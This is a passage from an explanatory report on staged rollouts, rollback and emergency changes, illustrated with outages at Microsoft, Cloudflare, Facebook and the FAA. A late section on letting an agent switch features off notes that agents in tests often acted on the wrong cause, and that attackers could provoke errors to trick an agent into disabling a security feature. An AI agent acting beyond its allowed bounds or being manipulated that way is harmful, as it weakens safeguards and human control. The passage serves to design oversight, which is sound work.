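The policy also has to cover maintenance and repairs. One of Front Door's October 2025 outages began when engineers, while cleaning up faulty data by hand, bypassed a protection system that had blocked it. Microsoft has since made such clean-ups go through the same stages as any other change.

Agents can still suggest improvements to checks. On about 5% of its services, Meta is testing a model that recommends thresholds for passing a check. Early results suggest that many thresholds could be looser without the checks missing more faults, but Meta has not yet shown the recommendations to the teams. At the shop, a person should approve any such proposal, and it should never be part of the change that the check will test. Replaying the proposed check against past incidents would show the reviewer which ones it would have missed.

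### The cost for small companies

After Cloudflare's December outage, Gergely argued in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that staged configuration rollouts make little sense for smaller companies. Building the system takes engineers away from the product, and using it slows down every release. He thinks staging is worthwhile only when stability matters more than quick changes.

The cost of building staged rollouts is now the weaker part of this argument, because companies can buy percentage rollouts from flag services or use AppConfig, though they still have to set these tools up properly. AWS's *Working with deployment strategies* notes that AppConfig needs permission to roll back when an alarm goes off. A company that picks the recommended deployment strategy but never connects an alarm gets a slower rollout with no automatic stop.

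Waiting is a bigger problem for small companies than for large ones, because errors take longer to detect with less traffic. A company with 10 requests a second would need about 65 hours to detect a 0.2% error rate with a 1% canary. If it copied Google's or Microsoft's release stages, it would delay every change and still catch very few problems.

But a small shop doesn't need to find such small faults during a rollout. It could apply the new timeout to 10% of its traffic for 10 minutes and look only for obvious damage. Failures from the 200-millisecond timeout would show up in less than a minute. Even if the shop took 10 minutes to stop it, 180 requests would fail, compared with 4,500 in a 25-minute global failure. A person doesn't have to watch during those 10 minutes, and an agent can work on something else.

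The shop could reserve even this short wait for settings that can break the whole site, and release a change to a button's wording immediately. If it has only one server, it can release the change to a few users at a time or compare the errors before and after the change. Gergely's advice best suits a new company with a few dozen customers, whose traffic is too low for any canary to be informative. Such a company would do better to set fixed bounds on its most dangerous values and keep the old values ready to restore.

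For urgent changes, Microsoft says companies can shorten the stages but should still run the health checks as quickly as possible. Even a one-minute stage at 1% of the invented shop's traffic would include 600 requests, enough to show that an emergency fix was breaking the site.

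## When staged rollout fails and how to undo a change

A staged rollout can catch a fault only if the fault affects something the software measures while the rollout is running. A crash may come after the last health check, a defect may not appear until traffic is heavy months later, and some bad settings never cause an error. In these cases, the company has to undo a change that has already reached everyone, sometimes without its usual tools.

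### A crash after the last check

Microsoft's Front Door network failed on 29 October 2025 even though it had staged rollouts, health checks and an automatic copy of the last known good configuration. Customers had trouble from 15:45 UTC until 00:05 the next day, according to IsDown's *Information* (2025), a copy of Microsoft's status notice. InfoQ (2025) lists Microsoft 365, Xbox Live and thousands of customers' websites among the services affected.

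Front Door translates each customer's settings into files that its servers can read. Tiwari and colleagues explain that a particular sequence of changes, spread across two versions of the translating software, produced files incompatible with the servers. Each server loaded the new files, began using them and reported success. A background task then cleared the old files from memory, and a bug in that task crashed the server's main process.

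By then the bad files had passed every stage of the rollout, and the system had automatically saved the new configuration as the last known good copy. The main process controlled all the others on its server, so each crash stopped that server from handling traffic. Restarting meant reloading hundreds of thousands of customer configurations, which took about 4.5 hours.

Front Door's checks at each stage also rechecked the earlier stages, so a slower rollout might have caught the crash in the first group. But a change then reached the whole network within minutes. Servers now finish the cleanup before they report success, which should expose this kind of fault within 10 seconds. If the main process crashes anyway, the rest of the server keeps working with the old settings. Engineers can return to any earlier known good version with one click.

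A setting that loads without errors may still be faulty. The invented shop could keep the last ten versions of each setting, record how long each ran without trouble, and call a version "known good" only after a full trouble-free day. The drawback is that restoring an older version undoes more of the legitimate changes made since. Microsoft has accepted this drawback for some of its own critical services, which it moved to separate servers running on day-old configuration.

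### A defect that waited for load

On 12 November 2026 many Microsoft 365 customers lost access to their email. The outage began at 16:20 UTC and lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026). Some customers recovered sooner. Redmond (2026) reports in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* that messages began to arrive again after nearly 18 hours.

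A code defect caused the Microsoft 365 outage, and nobody had changed a setting that day. According to Microsoft's preliminary report, summarised in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026), the defect came from a July update to the servers that route Microsoft 365 traffic. The update had passed its load tests and then run worldwide for more than three months. Under heavy load, parts of an internal Windows process interfered with each other and used up the server's processor and memory. The problem was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, but the load tests had concentrated on older, weaker ones.

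Microsoft's final report (2026) lists three conditions that together triggered the defect: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. The preliminary report had attributed the lost capacity, nearly 14% of the total, to an unrelated problem the day before. With 14% of the servers missing, each remaining server has to carry about 16% more traffic, before adding the traffic from Teams. When one server stopped responding, its traffic moved to the next, which then failed too. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

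No reasonable bake time would have caught this, because the three conditions did not coincide until November. To find the problem sooner, Microsoft would have had to create those conditions in a load test on its newest machines.

The delay also made the defect hard to undo. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president, wrote that because the bug was several months old, the company's normal rollback and feature flags were "unable to quickly revert the change". Rolling back to June's software would presumably have removed months of other updates too, so engineers wrote a new update that returned the faulty part of Windows to its earlier behaviour. Waiting traffic overwhelmed each server again when it came back.

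Companies often remove a flag soon after a release to keep their code tidy. For code that handles all of a company's traffic, it may be worth keeping the flag until the code has been through the busiest day of the year.

### Losses without an error

A change to setting B, the shop's fraud threshold, can pass every stage without a technical fault. Suppose raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 lets through 1,000 extra orders a day, and 40% of them are fraudulent and cost the shop $50 each.

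**daily loss = 1,000 × 0.40 × $50 = $20,000**

By the time the first losses appear, the shop has accepted 30 days of bad orders and will lose $600,000, although hardly any of that loss is in its accounts yet. If the shop had applied the new threshold to only 1% of orders for those 30 days, it would have lost $6,000. The 80-minute rollout plan that works for Setting A would have released Setting B to everyone before any cardholder complained.

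The other 600 extra orders a day are legitimate, so the higher threshold also brings in money. The change is profitable only if the shop earns more than $33.33 on each of them.

The shop can learn the answer sooner, and at almost no cost, by leaving the threshold at 0.80, listing the blocked orders that 0.95 would have let through, and having staff contact 100 of those customers. If about 40 of their orders turn out to be fraudulent, the true share of fraud among the listed orders is probably between 30% and 50%, which is enough for the shop to reject the change within days.

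Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made its coding agent worse in spring 2026. In one of them, on 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default for how much the model reasons before it answers, because some users were waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. Its tests had shown only slightly lower quality. Users soon complained that the agent seemed less intelligent, but most kept the new default. Anthropic restored the old one after 34 days.

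On 16 April Anthropic added a line to the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, to limit the length of its answers. Several weeks of testing had found no harm. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. The remaining change was a code bug that made the agent forget its earlier reasoning.

None of these changes stopped the agent from working. They affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a vague general decline. At first, Anthropic found them hard to tell from the usual variation in feedback. Small drops in quality also take a lot of data to confirm. By the formula for canary sizes, detecting a fall in an agent's success rate from 60% to 57% takes about 4,200 tasks in each group. Anthropic has promised longer trial periods, broader tests and gradual rollouts for changes that could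 make the agent less capable.

### Finding what changed

Engineers have to find a change before they can undo it, which took about 14 hours at Rogers. A single chronological log of every change to code, settings and flags would shorten the search, because engineers wouldn't have to guess which team's log to open.

For each change, the log should give the old and new values, who made it, and when it reached each group of machines. The time when somebody pressed save is not enough, because a staged change can reach its last users hours later. The log should also cover things that people don't usually think of as releases:

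- changes to permissions, which altered Cloudflare's bot file in November 2025;
- files that software rebuilds on a schedule;
- maintenance and shifts of traffic, which helped trigger the Microsoft 365 outage.

The shop makes 200 changes a day, so about eight fall within the last hour. An agent could read all eight in a minute or two and rule out those that affect unrelated services. The most recent change is the first one to check, but the cause may be much older. A defect that went untriggered for 100 days would have 20,000 later changes after it in the log.

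Comparing failing machines with healthy ones is often more informative than looking at the order of events. At Knight Capital, the one faulty server was also the only one without the new code. If the engineers had noticed this, they would have had good reason to leave the other seven unchanged.

#### When the record is wrong

A log is useful only if it matches the values that machines are using. An engineer might raise a limit by hand on three servers during an incident and forget to log the change. This difference between the log and the live system is called drift. Software detects it by regularly comparing the live values with the log and listing any differences.

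Letting the software correct the differences too is risky. A similar system at Facebook caused a 2.5-hour outage in September 2010, the company's worst in more than four years. The system looked for invalid configuration values in the cache, a temporary copy kept for speed, and replaced them with values from the permanent store. Facebook's *More details on today's outage* (2010) explains that this worked for brief problems with the cache but did far more damage than it fixed when the permanent store itself was invalid.

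Drift can also be deliberate. If the engineer's higher limit keeps the three servers running, restoring the recorded value will bring back the incident. The software should normally report drift and let a person decide whether to correct the server or the record. It can safely correct one server whose value differs from the other 99. If all 100 differ from the record, the record is probably wrong.

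### Rollback, kill switch or repair

Once engineers have a likely cause, they can restore the earlier version, turn off the affected feature or write a fix. Restoring a value that worked an hour ago is usually safest. Turning off the feature with a kill switch can be quicker and leaves other changes in place, but it may put the system into an untested state, which is how Cloudflare's December 2025 outage began.

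| Situation | Best first move | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| A new value is failing and the old one worked an hour ago | Restore the old value | Something else now depends on the new one |
| One new feature is failing in a release with other needed changes | Turn off its flag | The code for "off" has not run recently |
| An old defect has appeared and there is no recent change to reverse | Reduce the load while engineers write a repair | A hurried repair adds another fault |
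| Several changes could be responsible | Undo half of them and see whether the errors stop | Some of the changes depend on each other |
| The change has already deleted data or shipped orders | Stop further harm before repairing anything | Restoring the setting looks like a full recovery |

Restoring Setting B to 0.80 is easy, but the shop would also have to review the extra orders from the past 30 days, cancel any it has not shipped, and set money aside for the rest.

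#### At once or in stages

A rollback is itself a change and can fail. But testing it gradually takes time, and the harm done in that time varies greatly between settings. While the bad database timeout is on every server, 300 of the shop's requests fail each second. Trying the old value on one server for ten minutes before restoring it everywhere would cause almost 180,000 more failed requests. A one-minute trial would cause about 18,000, which is probably acceptable if anyone doubts the old value. If the shop was using that value an hour ago, it should restore it everywhere immediately.

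The fraud threshold costs $20,000 a day, or about $14 a minute. A ten-minute check of the rollback is worth doing because the delay costs only about $140.

Restarting many servers is different because the danger comes from them all starting at once. Google's restarting programs overloaded their database in June 2025, and Microsoft's servers failed again in November 2026 under the traffic that had built up. Engineers should let traffic back gradually, even though some customers will wait longer. They could admit 10% of visitors at first and show the rest a holding page.

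The last step is to make sure the change doesn't return. A scheduled job or an agent that still has the task "make slow pages fail faster" could apply it again. The shop should lock the setting until someone has closed the incident. After its October outage, Microsoft blocked all changes to Front Door configurations until 5 November while it added safeguards. This protected the network, but customers could not change their own settings for a week.

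### When the old setting is no longer safe

Restoring an old value is safe only if the things it depends on haven't changed. Suppose the shop shortened its database timeout from 3,000 to 2,000 milliseconds and its page timeout from 4,000 to 2,500. If an engineer restores only the database timeout, it will be longer than the page timeout, so the engineer needs to restore both together.

Other common reasons are:

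- Traffic has grown, so an old limit is now too low.
- The new version has saved data in a form that the old version can't read.
- The old address belongs to a server that the company has since switched off.
- The change closed a security hole, and undoing it would open the hole again.

All of these problems become more likely the older the saved value is. A company can reduce the danger by running the value through the same quick checks as a new one before restoring it, so that its format, range and linked settings are tested against current rules.

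Security fixes are the hardest changes to undo. If an online shop's new firewall rule blocks real customers, removing it restores their access but also lets attackers in. The shop may do better to keep the rule on its most sensitive pages, such as staff logins, and remove it elsewhere until engineers have a narrower version.

Changes to stored data need planning before the release. For example, if the delivery-date feature saves dates in a new format, the shop could first release code that reads both formats. It would start writing the new format only after that code is running everywhere. Engineers can then turn off the feature without losing access to orders placed while it was on.

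### Losing the tools for the repair

Some changes disable the tools that would reverse them. On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline after engineers doing routine maintenance issued a command to check the capacity of the backbone, the network that links Facebook's data centres. According to Data Center Frontier's *Facebook* (2021), which reproduces the company's explanation, the command instead took down every backbone connection. A bug in an audit tool kept it from blocking the command.

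A safety feature then made things worse. Facebook's smaller sites ran the servers that browsers use to find its services. Each site was designed to stop announcing itself to the internet if it lost contact with the data centres, on the assumption that the site itself was faulty. This is sensible when one site has a problem, but when the whole backbone failed, every site withdrew, and nobody could find Facebook even though these servers were still running.

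Facebook's engineers could not reach the data centres over the normal network. A message to NANOG (2021), a mailing list for network operators, quotes the company as saying that its "out-of-band" network, a separate connection for emergencies, was also down. Many internal repair tools had stopped working too, because they relied on the same address servers. Data Center Dynamics' *Facebook blames major outage on maintenance work* reports that employees were locked out of their offices and could not use the company's security login.

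Technicians therefore had to go to the data centres, where getting through physical security took extra time. They then could not turn everything on at once, because power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts and a sudden return could have damaged electrical systems. The outage lasted between five and seven hours, depending on the account. The Internet Society notes that Rogers had a similar problem in 2022, when its emergency network depended on the one that had failed.

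Before changing a network, login or permission setting, engineers should ask whether they could still reverse it if the change cut them off. One protection is a timer on the machine that restores the old setting after five minutes unless the machine receives a confirmation. If the new setting has cut the connection, no confirmation arrives and the old setting returns. Many routers have this feature, though it only helps with settings that the machine can reverse on its own.

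An agent can also become unavailable, either because it reaches the shop's systems through the network that has failed or because the company that runs its model has its own outage. At least two people should know how to restore important settings without it, from stored copies that don't depend on the main system.

#### Testing the way back

A rollback is easiest to test during the first stage of a release. The rollout software can apply the new value to the canary, restore the old one, check that the canary recovers, and apply the new value again. This test adds a few minutes for Setting A and will reveal a missing permission or a program that reads its settings only at startup.

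A staged rollout won't show how long a full recovery takes. The 4.5-hour reload of Microsoft's Front Door became a problem only when many servers had to restart. A company can measure reload time by restarting one server with no stored settings in memory. By December 2025 Microsoft had cut the time to about an hour by keeping a local copy of the settings on each server, and was aiming for less than ten minutes.

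People also need practice, which is why Cloudflare held drills for its emergency access. Each month, the shop could ask whoever is on duty to restore one setting in a test environment using only the written instructions.

### Emergency changes

Sometimes waiting for a staged rollout is more dangerous than risking a bad change. Attackers may already be using a security hole, or the shop may be losing hundreds of requests a second because of a fault. An emergency procedure should list which checks people can shorten, because tired engineers will otherwise decide for themselves.

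The quickest checks should always stay, since skipping them saves almost nothing.

| Check | In an emergency |
|---|---|
| Format, range and caps | Keep, because they take milliseconds |
| Canary | Shorten to about a minute |
| Slow tests and traffic replay | Run them during the release and stop it if they fail |
| Written approval | Replace with spoken agreement from a second engineer, who reviews the change in writing the next day |
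| Entry in the change log | Keep, so that others can find the change |

Only people on duty for the affected service should be able to use this route, and only after declaring an incident. Requiring a declaration keeps people in a hurry from using the emergency route for ordinary changes. The shop should review every emergency setting within a day. Letting these settings expire automatically would be risky, because restoring the old value could bring the emergency back while everyone is asleep.

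Nobody should be able to turn off the protection system. Front Door's smaller outage, on 9 October 2025, followed a bypass of that system during a manual clean-up, and Microsoft puts the impact at about 6% in Europe and 16% in Africa. During a repair, a block may be the only sign that a change is dangerous, even if it feels like an obstacle.

#### Whether an agent may switch something off

The argument for letting an agent act alone is that it saves time. In December 2025, Cloudflare's engineers began reversing a change 21 minutes after declaring an incident. The same delay in reversing the shop's bad database timeout would mean 378,000 failed requests.

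An agent often has to guess the cause of a problem, and in the *SRE-Marathon* tests, agents often acted on the wrong thing. Turning off the wrong feature adds a second problem. Turning off a security feature could also help an attacker, who might even cause errors on purpose to get the agent to do it.

When a fault appears during a rollout, ordinary software can restore the old value by a fixed rule and no agent is necessary. An agent is more useful when the cause is unclear and someone has to compare logs from several services. It could then act alone if all of these are true:

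- The feature is on a list that people wrote beforehand, and it is not a safeguard.
- Someone has tested the "off" position within the past month.
- Ordinary monitoring confirms that customers are being harmed.
- The agent alerts a person immediately and can't turn the feature back on.

The agent should also be limited to one such action per incident. If turning off the recommendations panel doesn't help, the agent has probably misunderstood the problem, and a person should take over. The agent could also restore a database timeout that was in use within the past day, because the shop already allows it to change that setting within fixed bounds.

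### The dispute over rushed fixes in November 2026

In mid-November 2026, the United States had several outages within a few days. Microsoft 365 failed on 12 November, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights nationwide the next day. Customers of several large banks then had trouble with their accounts, and an internal network at the National Security Agency (NSA) went down.

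Many people blamed the outages on hurried security fixes. AI models had become very good at finding software flaws, and attackers had similar models, so companies were under pressure to install fixes quickly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, traces the claim to a report in *The Washington Sun*, in which three people familiar with private talks said that bank executives and the NSA had given Congress this explanation. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner also linked botched fixes to the NSA and bank outages.

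The amount of patching had grown. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October 2026, up from about 170 a year earlier. Bank of America had 3,000 of its own staff and 1,000 hired contractors repairing flaws found by one AI model. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) quotes a security executive who said emergency fixes often go into core systems within hours and without full testing.

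This makes the claim plausible for the banks and the NSA but is not strong evidence. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, Warner's office may have heard the same private explanation, and several of the experts run companies that sell security or IT products. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said there was no indication that the outages were related.

The two outages with the most detailed later explanations don't fit the claim well. Microsoft blamed a defect that had been in place since July. Planned maintenance, which can include security fixes, reduced capacity and helped trigger the defect, but Microsoft considers such maintenance normal and says it wouldn't have caused any disruption without the defect.

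The FAA disruption began with a new router in Arkansas, part of a move from copper lines to fibre. Technicians had tried and failed to install it on 21 October, and tried again on 13 November. Associated Press' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports testimony by the agency's head, Bryan Bedford, that the router was having trouble because of a flaw in the fibre line and that the technician "ultimately forced it through". The router then flooded the network with messages, which disrupted radar and communications at 17 control centres.

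The companies disagree about who was at fault. The contractor, L3Harris, blames an incompatibility between two types of router. The router's maker said the router "functioned as it was configured by the installer" (Hanson, 2026, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*). If the maker is right, this was a familiar kind of configuration failure, in which someone overrode a warning. Neither account involves a rushed fix for a flaw that AI had found.

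Experts also disagree about what to do with so many fixes. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that the person approving a fix sees the recommendation but not the systems it affects. Reviewers of configuration changes have the same problem. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance thinks some disruption is unavoidable for now and expects it to decline as companies fix the old flaws.

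Most security fixes may not need the emergency route. Attackers are known to have used 1,363, or 1.4%, of the about 100,000 flaws made public in 2026. A company can't be sure in advance which flaws attackers will use, and AI may help them exploit more. But the company could use the emergency route when attackers are already using a flaw or can easily reach the affected system from the internet, and release other fixes in ordinary stages.
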